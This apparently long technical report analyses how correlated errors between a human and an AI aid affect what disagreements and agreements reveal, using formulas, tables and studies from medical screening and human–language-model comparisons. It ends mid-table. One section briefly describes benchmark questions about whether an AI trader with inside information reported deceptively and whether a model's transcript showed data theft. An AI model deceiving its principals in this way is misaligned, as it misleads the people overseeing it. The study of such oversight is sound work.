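Suppose the aid is still right in 90% of cases and the human in 80%, but both are wrong in 60 cases out of 1,000, where independent errors would give 20. The aid still makes 100 errors in total and the human 200. The 40 extra shared errors therefore leave 40 fewer cases in which only the aid is wrong, and 40 fewer in which only the human is wrong:

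| | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aid right** | 760 | 140 | 900 |
| **Aid wrong** | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The two now disagree in 180 cases instead of 260. The aid is wrong in 40 of the 180, or 22%, down from 31%.

The *error covariance*, *c*, is the share of cases that both get wrong minus the share that independent errors would produce:

$$c=P(\text{both wrong})-(1-a)(1-h)$$

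Here it is 0.06 − 0.02, or 0.04. Both kinds of disagreement shrink by *c*, so the odds that the aid is wrong become

$$\frac{P(W\mid D)}{P(\text{not }W\mid D)}=\frac{(1-a)h-c}{a(1-h)-c}$$

Shi and colleagues express the two kinds of disagreement in the same way, call *c* the excess joint error, and use it to show how shared errors limit what a team can achieve. An arbiter who picked the right answer whenever either party had it would be right in 98% of cases if errors were independent, but in only 94% of the cases in the table above.

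It helps to have a version of *c* that doesn't depend so much on how common errors are. The *error correlation* is

$$\varphi=\frac{c}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,h(1-h)}}$$

In the running example the denominator is 0.12, so a *c* of 0.04 is a φ of 0.33. A φ of 1 would mean that the two parties make their errors in exactly the same cases, which is impossible if one makes more errors than the other. Here the overlap is greatest when all 100 of the aid's errors fall among the human's 200, which gives a *c* of 0.08 and a φ of 0.67. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) gives the corresponding limit on *c* for a pair of medical tests, which in this notation is the smaller accuracy minus the product of the two accuracies.

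The covariance can also be negative. If the human and the aid never made the same mistake, *c* would be −0.02 and the aid would be wrong in a third of disagreements. That is only slightly more than the 31% for independent errors, because independent errors seldom coincide.

| *c* | φ | Share of cases with a disagreement | Chance the aid is wrong after a disagreement | Share of the aid's errors that a disagreement exposes | Chance the aid is wrong after agreement |
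|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 80% | 0.027 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 40% | 0.073 |
| 0.0675 | 0.56 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 12.5% | 0.100 |
| 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% | 0.111 |

### The point where a disagreement stops counting against the aid

In the third row of the table, a disagreement gives no evidence about whether the aid is wrong. The aid is wrong in 10% of all cases and in 10% of disagreements. The human is right in only 12.5% of the cases that the aid gets wrong, and wrong in 12.5% of the cases that the aid gets right. A disagreement is therefore equally probable whether the aid is right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

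To find this neutral point for any pair, set the posterior odds equal to the prior odds of (1 − *a*)/*a* and solve for *c*:

$$c^*=\frac{a(1-a)(2h-1)}{2a-1}$$

Above this value, a disagreement is evidence that the aid is *right*. The human makes nearly all of the aid's mistakes and many others, so when the two disagree, the most likely explanation is a mistake that only the human made. In the last row, the human makes every mistake that the aid makes, so the human is never right when they disagree.

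The neutral point requires less overlap in errors when the aid is much better than the human. It takes a φ of 0.56 with an aid that is right 90% of the time, but only 0.15 with the same human and an aid that is right 99% of the time. In the second case, the human, who is right 80% of the time overall, would be right in just 19% of the cases the aid gets wrong. Those cases may well be unusually difficult, so a figure that low is plausible. In the earlier calculation, which assumed independent errors, a disagreement raised the chance that this aid is wrong from 1% to 4%, but modest overlap is enough to eliminate that increase.

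If the human is more accurate than the AI, no neutral point exists, because the formula for *c*\* gives a value above the largest possible covariance.

### Stronger, equal and weaker aids

Whether shared errors make a disagreement less informative depends on which party is more accurate and on what "informative" means.

Shared errors remove equal numbers of cases from the two kinds of disagreement. The difference between them therefore stays the same, at *a* − *h*, while the total shrinks. Writing *P(D)* for the share of cases with a disagreement, the posterior is

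$$P(W\mid D)=\frac12-\frac{a-h}{2P(D)}$$

For a given difference in accuracy, the posterior probability that the aid is wrong moves further from one half as disagreements become rarer. It falls if the aid is more accurate and rises if the human is. If they are equally accurate, it stays at exactly one half, whatever the covariance. Someone who knows both accuracies and how often the two answers differ can use the formula to calculate this probability without measuring *c* separately.

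Shared errors make a disagreement weaker evidence against an aid that is more accurate than the human, and stronger evidence against one that is less accurate. If an aid is 80% accurate, the human is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they disagree in 260 of 1,000 cases, and the aid is wrong in 180 of those, or 69%. With a *c* of 0.04, the aid is wrong in 140 of 180 disagreements, or 78%, and the likelihood ratio rises from 9 to 14. The 40 extra shared errors halve the cases where only the human is wrong, from 80 to 40, but remove less than a quarter of those where only the aid is wrong.

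A different measure is how much a person learns, on average, from comparing the two answers. Information theory measures uncertainty in *bits*. Someone who gives a hypothesis a probability *p* has an uncertainty of

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Uncertainty, measured by the binary entropy *H*, is 1 bit at even odds and zero when the person is certain. Before an 80% accurate person compares answers with a 90% accurate aid, the uncertainty about whether the aid is wrong is *H*(0.1), or 0.469 bits. If their errors are independent, the remaining uncertainty is 0.890 bits in the 26% of cases where they disagree and 0.179 bits in the 74% where they agree. The average is 0.364 bits, so the comparison provides 0.105 bits of information. If their errors have a covariance *c* of 0.04, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.447 bits, so the comparison provides only 0.022 bits.

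| Aid's accuracy | Human's accuracy | Chance the aid is wrong after a disagreement, *c* = 0 | The same, *c* = 0.04 | Average information, *c* = 0 | The same, *c* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.105 bits | 0.022 bits |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.182 bits | 0.113 bits |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.358 bits | 0.275 bits |

The average falls in all three rows, even the last, where each disagreement is stronger evidence. Disagreements are rarer, and agreement is a weaker guarantee than before. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise found that positive dependence among sources can seriously reduce the value of their information.

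However, more overlap can also increase the information. In the running example, the average falls to zero at the neutral point and then rises to 0.016 bits at the largest possible covariance, where a disagreement proves that the aid is right. In *Combining Overlapping Information*, Clemen (1987) also reported that shared information among experts can affect a posterior in surprising ways.

Shared errors do not change which answer to choose based on the two accuracies alone, because the more accurate party is right in most yes/no disagreements, whatever the covariance between the two parties' errors.

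### Errors that no disagreement exposes

Shared errors do harm mainly in the cases where the human and the aid agree. If their errors are independent, the human contradicts the aid in 80 of its 100 mistakes, and a hospital that reviewed every disagreement would find those 80. At a *c* of 0.04, it would find 40, and the other 60 would pass as confirmed answers.

To the people involved, this might look like an improvement. Both accuracies are unchanged, and the person and the AI aid agree more often, so the review panel has 180 cases to discuss instead of 260. But when they agree, their shared answer is now wrong in 60 of 820 cases, or 7.3%. Someone who assumed the errors were independent would put the figure at 2.7%.

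*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) describes shared errors in a system where two AI agents triaged the same 82,332 cases. Each agent was wrong in just under 20% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%. Of the system's 17,000 errors, 57% occurred where the agents agreed, so an alarm that went off only when they disagreed would have missed those errors.

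The same problem affects larger groups. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a user can't tell a unanimously right panel from a unanimously wrong one. If the advisers tend to make similar errors, unanimous mistakes can be more common than they would be if the errors were independent. A user who treats the votes as independent evidence will then trust the panel too much, even if none of the advisers has malfunctioned.

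With more than two possible answers, it also matters whether both parties give the *same* wrong answer. Suppose there are four options, *c* is 0.04, and both parties are wrong in 60 of 1,000 cases. If they always choose the same wrong option, they agree in all 60, and the aid is wrong in 22% of disagreements. If each picks a wrong option at random, they disagree in 40 of the 60. Of the resulting 220 disagreements, only the aid is right in 140, only the human in 40, and neither in 40. The aid is then wrong in 36% of disagreements and the human is right in 18%, compared with 34% and 29% for independent errors.

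Shared difficulty can both raise the chance that the aid is wrong and lower the chance that the human is right.

### Shared misses and shared false alarms

A human and an aid may miss the same tumours without raising the same false alarms, or the reverse. Dendukuri and Joseph therefore use two covariances for a pair of tests. In the notation used here, *c*<sub>1</sub> is the covariance among cases with the condition, and *c*<sub>0</sub> is the covariance among cases without it. Each is subtracted from the matching terms in the formulas for the two directions of disagreement:

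$$P(W\mid \text{aid yes, human no})=\frac{(1-\pi)\left[(1-sp_A)sp_H-c_0\right]}{(1-\pi)\left[(1-sp_A)sp_H-c_0\right]+\pi\left[se_A(1-se_H)-c_1\right]}$$

$$P(W\mid \text{aid no, human yes})=\frac{\pi\left[(1-se_A)se_H-c_1\right]}{\pi\left[(1-se_A)se_H-c_1\right]+(1-\pi)\left[sp_A(1-sp_H)-c_0\right]}$$

The cautious human from earlier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the aid has 0.90 for both, and the base rate is 1%. In this example, *c*<sub>1</sub> is 0.04 and *c*<sub>0</sub> is 0.02, each roughly half of the maximum for its group.

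| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the aid answers "yes": chance it is wrong** | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| **Only the human answers "yes": chance the aid is wrong** | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| **Both answer "yes": chance they are wrong** | 41% | 77% |
| **Both answer "no": chance they are wrong** | 1 in 4,233 | 1 in 1,445 |

Shared errors hardly change the evidence in a disagreement. People without tumours outnumber people with tumours by 99 to 1, so most cases flagged by only one party are still false alarms. Shared errors change the evidence from agreement much more. In 20,000 cases, they raise the number of joint false alarms from the 99 that independent errors would produce to 495, compared with about 150 tumours that both parties find.

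The formulas for independent errors matched the screening records of Lehnen and colleagues, but at such a low base rate they would have come close even if the radiologists and the software had shared many errors. The match supports the argument about base rates, but it is very weak evidence that the errors were independent.

Shared misses matter more when the condition is common. At a base rate of 50%, the aid had a 64% chance of being wrong when only the cautious human said "yes". If the two share misses but not false alarms, with a *c*<sub>1</sub> of 0.04 and a *c*<sub>0</sub> of zero, that chance drops to 47%, so the aid's "no" is more likely to be right than wrong.

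The drop also undoes the gain calculated earlier, when answering "yes" in every disagreement raised accuracy to almost 92%, above the aid's 90%. That policy relies on one party catching the tumours that the other misses. With the shared misses, the share of tumours that at least one of them flags falls from 98% to 94%, and the policy's accuracy falls to 89.75%, just below the aid's own. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) describes the same effect for veterinary tests. Dependence in sensitivity makes it less useful to count an animal as positive if either test is positive, and dependence in specificity makes it less useful to require both.

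### Correlated errors without shared blind spots

Errors can correlate across all cases even when *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>0</sub> are both zero. Suppose a human and an aid each have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, and 200 of 1,000 patients have a tumour. Each misses 80 tumours and raises 40 false alarms, for an error rate of 12%. If these errors were independent across all 1,000 cases, about 14 would coincide.

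Suppose instead that the two parties' errors are independent only within each group. Each party misses 40% of the 200 tumours, so both miss 16%, or 32. Both also raise a false alarm in 2 of the other 800 patients. That makes 34 shared errors, more than twice the 14 expected if errors were independent across all patients, and φ is 0.19. The errors are correlated because both parties find tumours harder than healthy scans, but the aid missing a particular tumour does not make it more likely that the human missed it too.

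The general relation is

$$c=\pi c_1+(1-\pi)c_0+\pi(1-\pi)(sp_A-se_A)(sp_H-se_H)$$

The last term is zero if either party is equally accurate on tumours and healthy scans, so the products in the report's first table were exact only under this condition. The term is negative if one party is weaker on tumours and the other on healthy scans, which can make their errors look less related than they are.

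The formula with a single *c* remains correct on average over all yes/no disagreements, whatever the source of the covariance. However, *c* calculated from pooled records can be positive even if the human and the aid don't share blind spots. Using the pooled figure in the two directional formulas would correct for a dependence that may not exist within either group.

### Overlapping evidence of different strengths

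For graded evidence, the natural measure of dependence is the correlation, ρ, between the strength of the human's evidence and the strength of the aid's, among cases that are all present or all absent. Sorkin and Woods modelled a human operator and an automatic alarm as monitoring two noisy, partly correlated channels. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, modelled a group of observers similarly and showed how the best possible performance depends on the number of observers, the correlation and the spread of their abilities.

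For two observers with bell-curve evidence, the best possible combination has

$$d'^2=\frac{d_A'^2+d_H'^2-2\rho\,d_A'd_H'}{1-\rho^2}$$

With ρ at zero this reduces to the sum of squares used earlier. For the aid with a *d*′ of 2.56 and the human with a *d*′ of 1.68, at a base rate of 50%, it gives:

| ρ | Combined *d*′ | Accuracy of the pair | Weight on the human's log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.07 | 93.7% | 1.00 |
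| 0.2 | 2.83 | 92.1% | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 2.66 | 90.8% | 0.47 |
| 0.66 | 2.56 | 90.0% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.64 | 90.6% | −0.61 |

The last column is the number by which an ideal Bayesian would multiply the human's log odds before adding them to the aid's, which get a weight of their own. The human's weight is

$$w_H=\frac{1-\rho\,d_A'/d_H'}{1-\rho^2}$$

and swapping the two *d*′ values gives the aid's. The human's weight reaches zero when ρ equals *d*′<sub>H</sub>/*d*′<sub>A</sub>, here 0.66. Someone who has the aid's graded evidence then gains nothing from the human's.

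Even a moderate correlation between the human's errors and the aid's means the human needs much stronger evidence to justify an override. Suppose the aid reports a 90% chance of a tumour. If their errors are independent, the human should overrule the aid when their own evidence against a tumour is stronger than 9 to 1. If the correlation is 0.4, the human's log odds get a weight of 0.47 and the aid's get 0.88, so the human needs evidence of about 63 to 1. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) estimated a correlation close to 0.4 for people and image classifiers in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*.

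The negative weight in the last row means that evidence from the human for a tumour should make an ideal Bayesian slightly *less* inclined to believe in one. This can happen if the same disturbance, such as a blurred patch, shifts both readings. At high correlations, the weaker observer's reading mainly measures that disturbance, so subtracting it removes error from the stronger reading. Steyvers and colleagues use an equivalent formula, and find that more correlation lowers a pair's accuracy only while ρ is below the ratio of the weaker ability to the stronger. I doubt anyone should treat a colleague's opinion as evidence for the opposite on this basis, since that would require a very precise estimate of ρ.

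*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more intuitive model, in which evidence consists of separate, equally informative *cues*. A person and an AI system each have some of the cues, and they may have some in common. If the two are equally capable and share a fraction λ of their cues, a Bayesian multiplies both parties' log odds by 1/(1 + λ). Two independent reports of 80% combine to 94%, as shown earlier. They combine to 86% if the two parties share half of their cues, and to 80% if they share all of them.

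Cues also explain why the human in the running example becomes redundant at a correlation of 0.66. The amount of evidence is proportional to the square of *d*′, so the human has 43 cues for every 100 that the aid has. If all 43 are among the aid's 100, the human knows nothing that the aid lacks, and the correlation is 0.66. Kong and colleagues prove that a Bayesian who combines the two sources is always more accurate than either alone, except in that situation. In their model, ρ can't go any higher for this pair, so negative weights, which require shared noise and not just shared evidence, never arise.

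A human who adds nothing beyond the aid's own evidence can still be useful to someone who sees only a "yes" or "no" from the aid. At a ρ of 0.66, a disagreement raises the chance that the aid is wrong from 10% to about 21%, because it suggests that the aid's evidence was weak. If the aid reported its probability instead of a bare answer, that person would already know how strong the evidence was.

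### Where shared errors come from

Engineers who build safety systems prefer backups that fail in different circumstances. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) applied this idea to a person who searches X-ray films for cancer with a computer's help. Unlike most methods for assessing human reliability, their approach to estimating how often the pair would fail centred on the correlation between human and machine failures.

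The most obvious source of correlated errors is shared inputs. *Two imperfect tests*, a chapter in a guide to the statistics of diagnostic tests, gives the example of two antibody tests, one on blood and one on milk. An infected animal that produces few antibodies will probably test negative on both. The chapter adds that independence is difficult, and often impossible, to demonstrate even for tests that use very different biological processes, so it recommends allowing for dependence where possible.

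Making an aid more capable doesn't remove this kind of overlap. Kong and colleagues show that if an AI system gains cues at random from a fixed pool, the share of its cues that the human already has stays the same on average. The share of the human's cues that the system also has keeps rising, so the human has less to add. A system with different training data or a different design could overlap less with the human, even if it were no more accurate.

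Some cases are also harder for everyone. Dendukuri and Joseph describe tests for an intestinal parasite. A severe infection puts more parasites in a stool sample, which makes them easier to see under a microscope. If severity also affects a second test, both tests will tend to miss the same mild infections.

Differences in difficulty can account for all of the covariance in the first table of this section. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 cases are easy, and in these the aid is always right and the human is right 90% of the time. In the other 200, the aid is right 50% of the time and the human 40%. Their overall accuracies are 90% and 80%, as before. Even if errors are independent within each group, both parties are wrong in 50% of 60% of the hard cases, which is 60 cases and a *c* of 0.04. In general, if a share *q* of cases is hard, and the aid's accuracy is lower by Δ<sub>A</sub> and the human's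 by Δ<sub>H</sub> in those cases, then

$$c=q(1-q)\,\Delta_A\Delta_H$$

A drop of 50 percentage points for both parties is large. If half of the cases were hard and both accuracies were only 20 points lower in those cases, *c* would be 0.01, and the chance that the aid is wrong after a disagreement would be 29% instead of 31%. Similarly, *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) concluded that ignoring a hidden factor that made two diagnostic tests dependent usually caused little bias, even if the factor had a moderate effect.

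If the human can recognise a hard case, they don't need a covariance. In the example, the aid is wrong in none of the 80 disagreements over easy cases and in 40 of the 100 over hard ones. Those figures are much more useful than the overall 22%, and they come from applying the original formula for independent errors to each group separately.

Keeping the two parties apart doesn't prevent this kind of dependence. Campagner and colleagues describe independence as the ideal situation in which neither party has seen the other's output, but their condition applies to a given case, so both parties can still be unreliable on the same difficult scan. The formulas in this report need the stronger condition of independence across all the scans that show a tumour, easy and hard together. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin and colleagues consider independence most plausible for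 easy cases, where human mistakes are occasional and random, and expect it to fail where certain groups of patients or certain flaws in an image mislead both parties.

An aid can also learn human mistakes from its training data. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin and colleagues mention medical systems that base their recommendations partly on physicians' past decisions. If physicians have regularly mistaken one condition for another, a system trained to reproduce their decisions will tend to make the same mistake. It may then agree with today's physicians in the cases where a second opinion would help most.

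Finally, a human who sees the aid's answer first may adopt it. In the earlier example of a human who copied the aid half the time, assuming independence gave a 39% chance that the aid was wrong, when the correct figure was 31%. The covariance of the errors is 0.06 − 0.10 × 0.15, or 0.045. Including it gives odds of 0.04 to 0.09 that the aid is wrong, which is 31%.

If a person copies the aid half of the time regardless of the case, the posterior doesn't change, but real assistance can affect some answers more than others. In one part of the study by Shi and colleagues, raters saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order and each with a short rationale, before choosing an answer. Committees of these raters were right on 61.7% of the questions, compared with 62.5% for committees without help. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, the committees' accuracy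 was 20.6% with help and 36.7% without. On the questions Sonnet got right, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with help.

These figures imply an error covariance of about 0.14 with assistance and 0.09 without. When exactly one party was right, Sonnet was wrong 40% of the time with assistance and 45% without. This difference would have been almost invisible in overall accuracy. Assistance might not explain all of it, because the raters may not have been assigned to the two conditions at random.

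## Estimating the probability from past cases, and what matched records show

The formulas so far need accuracies, a base rate and sometimes a covariance, and a mistake in any of them carries over into the result. A workplace with good records can instead look up past disagreements and count how often the aid turned out to be wrong.

### Counting past disagreements

Each record needs the true answer, the aid's answer, and the human's answer, written down before the human saw the aid's. Only the cases where the human and the aid disagreed are used, divided into those where only the aid said "yes" and those where only the human did. In each group, the share of cases in which the aid was wrong is an estimate of the chance that it will be wrong in the next disagreement of that kind.

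This count doesn't assume that errors are independent. In the earlier example with a covariance of 0.04, the human and the aid disagreed in 180 of 1,000 cases, and the aid was wrong in 40 of those 180. Counting gives the correct 22% without requiring anyone to know the covariance.

The count applies to future cases only if they resemble past ones. It may no longer apply if a hospital buys a new version of the aid, changes the aid's threshold or hires different radiologists.

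The mix of cases also has to match, but a count from a test set with extra cancers can be corrected. Suppose a set contains 1,000 scans with tumours and 1,000 without, and the aid alone flags 180 of the first group and 95 of the second. If 1% of patients in the clinic have a tumour, each scan without a tumour should count 99 times as much as each scan with one. That gives 9,405 false flags to 180 correct ones, so 98% of the flags are false, as calculated earlier for this base rate. This correction doesn't require independence either.

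### How many disagreements are enough

Suppose the aid was wrong in 31 of 100 past disagreements. The 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from 22% to 41%, calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. When the two disagree, the aid is very probably right more often than the human, but the estimate is rough.

The table shows how the interval narrows. Its last two columns give the number of cases a workplace would have to record, first for the running example, where the person and the aid disagree in 26% of cases, and then for a very accurate pair that disagrees in 6%.

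| Disagreements checked | Aid wrong | 95% interval | Cases needed if 26% are disagreements | Cases needed if 6% are disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 20–47% | 190 | 830 |
| 100 | 31 | 22–41% | 380 | 1,700 |
| 400 | 124 | 27–36% | 1,500 | 6,700 |
| 1,000 | 310 | 28–34% | 3,800 | 17,000 |

Sometimes we only need to know whether the person or the aid is right more often. If the aid is wrong in 31% of disagreements, a sample of about 50 disagreements has an 80% chance of showing that the aid is right more often. If it is wrong in 45%, the same chance requires about 780.

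Splitting the disagreements by direction makes the groups smaller, and one direction may contain few aid errors. In the screening study by Lehnen and colleagues, the software was wrong in 13 of the 1,041 cases that only a radiologist flagged. The interval around that 1.2% error rate runs from 0.7% to 2.1%, so the highest plausible rate is three times the lowest, even though the study covered about 15,000 examinations. Even if an aid made no errors in 100 disagreements, its true error rate in such cases could be 3%.

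All these intervals are calculated as if the disagreements were independent. If most of them come from one radiologist, or from several scans of the same patient, the real uncertainty is larger.

On yes/no questions, mistakes in the answer key move the estimate towards 50%, because each one reverses who is scored as right when the person and the aid disagree. If one entry in ten is wrong, an aid that is really wrong in 31% of disagreements will appear to be wrong in 35%.

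### Checking only the disagreements

Finding the true answer usually takes the most work, and may require a biopsy or years of follow-up. Since the calculation uses only the disagreements, researchers may be inclined to investigate only those cases.

AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, describes a breast-screening evaluation of 9,547 cases in which an AI product ran in the background. The project flagged a case for review when the AI would have recalled a woman whom the human readers had cleared, or would have cleared a woman whom they had recalled.

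Such a design is enough to estimate the chance that the aid is wrong when the two disagree. It also shows which party is more accurate and by how much. In the running example, the difference is 180 minus 80 cases in 1,000, or ten percentage points.

But the disagreements alone can't show how accurate either of them is, because they look the same whether the two share few errors or many. With 20 shared errors among the 740 agreements, the aid is right 90% of the time and the human 80%. With 200, the aid is right 72% of the time and the human 62%, and 27% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

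The remedy is to also check a random sample of the cases where the person and the AI agree. In a sample of 300, a reviewer should find about 8 wrong answers if errors are independent, and about 22 if the covariance is 0.04. This works less well in screening, where two readers who both answer "no" are wrong only once in thousands of cases. A hospital then has to wait to see which of the cleared women develop cancer.

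The reviewers can also miss the same things as the original readers. If a panel of radiologists decides who was right, it may dismiss a faint tumour that only the software detected, and the records will then list a correct flag as an error.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

Some statistical methods estimate error rates from the answers alone, without any cases where the true answer is known. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed one for cases where several clinicians assess the same patients. The method starts with a guess at each true answer, such as the majority's answer. It uses those guesses to estimate how often each clinician errs, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

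A simplified version shows how this is possible. On a yes/no question, take the share of cases in which two judges agree and subtract the share in which they disagree. If their errors are independent and their accuracies are *p* and *q*, the result is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). Now suppose the aid from the running example works with two humans who are each right 80% of the time. The aid agrees with each human in 74% of cases, and the humans agree with each other in 68%. The differences are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.36, and the aid's accuracy follows from them:

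$$(2a-1)^2=\frac{0.48\times 0.48}{0.36}=0.64$$

So 2*a* − 1 is 0.8 and *a* is 0.9, which is correct. (The other solution, an accuracy of 10%, drops out if the judges do better than chance.)

This depends entirely on the errors being independent. Suppose the two humans trained together and tend to make the same mistakes, so that they agree in 80% of cases and their error correlation φ is about 0.38. All three accuracies are unchanged, and the aid's errors are still independent of the humans'. But the last difference is now 0.60 instead of 0.36, and the method estimates that the aid is right 81% of the time and each human 89%. Those figures imply a 65% chance that the aid is wrong when it disagrees with one of the humans, but the true chance is 31%. Because the method counts the humans' agreement with each other as a sign that both are right, it ranks the aid below them, although the aid is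 the most accurate of the three.

With only one human and one aid, the answers from a single group of patients can't determine the error rates, even if independence holds. The answers fall into four combinations whose shares add up to 1, so they provide only three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: the base rate, two sensitivities and two specificities.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by adding a second group of patients with a different base rate. The second group adds three numbers but only one unknown, for a total of six each. The method assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, and it still requires conditional independence. Allowing for one covariance among people with the disease and another among people without it would raise the unknowns to eight, and the extra information would have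 to come from outside the data. For a person and an aid that read the same images, checking the true answers in a few hundred cases is usually safer.

### People and language models on safety questions

The study by Shi and colleagues has one of the largest sets of matched records, covering 3,957 questions from eight datasets and 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. Some questions asked whether an AI system's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction because it was unsafe. Others tested factual or cultural knowledge. The human answer to each question was the most common answer among three people, and the model's was its most common answer in five attempts.

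The human committees were right on 62.5% of the questions and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, exactly one of them would have been right on 46% of the questions, and Sonnet would have been wrong on 47% of those. In the records, exactly one was right on only 28% of the questions, and Sonnet was wrong on 45% of those. Assuming independence therefore greatly overestimated how often exactly one would be right, but it gave nearly the correct probability that Sonnet was the one in error. The earlier formula for shared errors predicts this result when two parties have similar accuracies.

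The overlap matters more for catching errors. The real committees were right on 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, whereas independent committees would have been right on 62.5%.

Another AI system, Google's Gemini, would have been a worse check on Sonnet than the human committees were. On the held-out test questions, the error correlation was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Gemini and the committees were about equally accurate, at 64.9% and 64.6%, but the committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.1% of the questions, while Gemini was right and Sonnet wrong on 7.9%.

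The 45% is an average over very different kinds of disagreement. Shi and colleagues also counted who was right within particular groups of questions, and for two groups their counts allow a split by direction:

| Questions | Kind of disagreement | Only the committee right | Only Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instructions to a household robot** | Committee would refuse, Sonnet would not | 48 | 15 | 76% |
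| | Sonnet would refuse, committee would not | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| **Reports by an AI trader with inside information** | Only Sonnet answers "deceptive" | 31 | 4 | 89% |
| | Only the committee answers "deceptive" | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| **Cultural knowledge** | Sonnet marks several options as true | 96 | 23 | 81% |
| | Sonnet marks exactly one option as true | 20 | 133 | 13% |
| **Which of two replies a user preferred** | Replies nearly identical | 42 | 25 | 63% |
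| | Other pairs | 28 | 75 | 27% |

These differences are large enough to change which answer to choose, but they don't necessarily carry over from one aid to another. When the committee would refuse a household instruction and Gemini would not, Gemini was wrong in 20 of 34 cases (59%). When Gemini would refuse and the committee would not, Gemini was wrong in 13 of 21 (62%). On these questions, knowing the direction of the disagreement helps a lot in predicting whether Sonnet is wrong, but hardly at all in predicting whether Gemini is.

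The researchers noticed these patterns in the same data that supply the counts, so the percentages probably exaggerate them. Some patterns may also be specific to one dataset. For example, nearly all the cultural questions (1,141 of 1,227) have exactly one true option, so an answer that marks several as true is almost certain to be wrong, and anyone who knew this could correct Sonnet without knowing anything about culture.

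Using such signals to pick the right answer also proved difficult. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing. Even with the rule that turned out best for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the human or the model alone, whichever was better. Routing rules they wrote from patterns in an earlier study recovered almost none of the possible gain. A count from one set of questions may therefore be a poor guide to another set.

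The overall figures have further limits. The researchers chose datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, so the model's error rate is high by design, and an aid in ordinary use may be right far more often. The human answers come from committees of three, and a single person is a weaker check. On the cultural questions, for example, committees were right 71% of the time and individuals 60%. The 45% also leaves out cases where the committee and the model gave different wrong answers, which happened on some questions with more than two possible answers.

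The study also shows how easily matched records can go wrong. On one dataset, the software mixed older answers into the unaided committees, giving them about seven members instead of three. They seemed better than the aided committees only because more people were voting. On another dataset, a program that required a strict answer format discarded 26% of the unaided answers without warning, but almost none from one of the aided groups. The researchers found and fixed both problems. They also reread a transcript where a model's verdict of "suspicious" seemed to have misled people, and found that it did contain the data theft the model had described. The answer key had apparently recorded whether the theft succeeded.

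### Disagreement after seeing the aid's answer

All these counts come from people who answered without help. Records from people who had already seen a model's suggestions are a poor substitute. As reported earlier, committees that saw Sonnet's suggestions corrected fewer of its errors. Shi and colleagues found the same with a second method, in which Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table shows both results, along with what happened to the cases in which exactly one party was right:

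| | Share of questions | Model wrong in those cases | Share of the model's errors on which the committee was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet, committee unaided** | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| **Sonnet, committee aided** | 18% | 40% | 21% |
| **Gemini, committee unaided** | 27% | 48% | 36% |
| **Gemini, committee aided** | 15% | 54% | 22% |

Disagreements became much rarer with both models after the committees saw the advice. When they did disagree, Sonnet was slightly less likely to be wrong than before and Gemini slightly more likely, so an objection was about as good a sign of a model error after advice as before it. The absence of an objection became weaker evidence that the model was right, because the committees failed to correct almost four fifths of each model's errors with help, compared with just under two thirds without it.

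The comparison isn't a clean experiment. People may not have been assigned randomly, and the table shows answers that Sonnet and Gemini gave on their own, which may differ from the suggestions people saw. But the difference is in the same direction for both models, as one would expect if some people copy the suggestions.

To estimate the chance that the aid is wrong when a person disagrees *after* seeing its advice, an analyst should count disagreements recorded at that stage. Disagreements between the aid and people's unaided answers are a different event, so the records should show whether people had seen the advice when they answered.

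### When a second human breaks the tie

The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled contain 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people, including dermatologists and specialists in colonoscopy. Many cases had answers from several people who worked without the AI system's advice. The researchers could therefore take every pair of people who answered the same case and, when the first disagreed with the AI system, look up the second person's answer.

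As reported earlier, the AI system was wrong in 38% of its disagreements with one person. When it was right, the second human agreed with it 71% of the time. When it was wrong, the second human rejected its answer 47% of the time. Multiplying these rates by the shares of cases in the bottom row gives the rest of the table:

| | AI system wrong | AI system right | Chance the AI system is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
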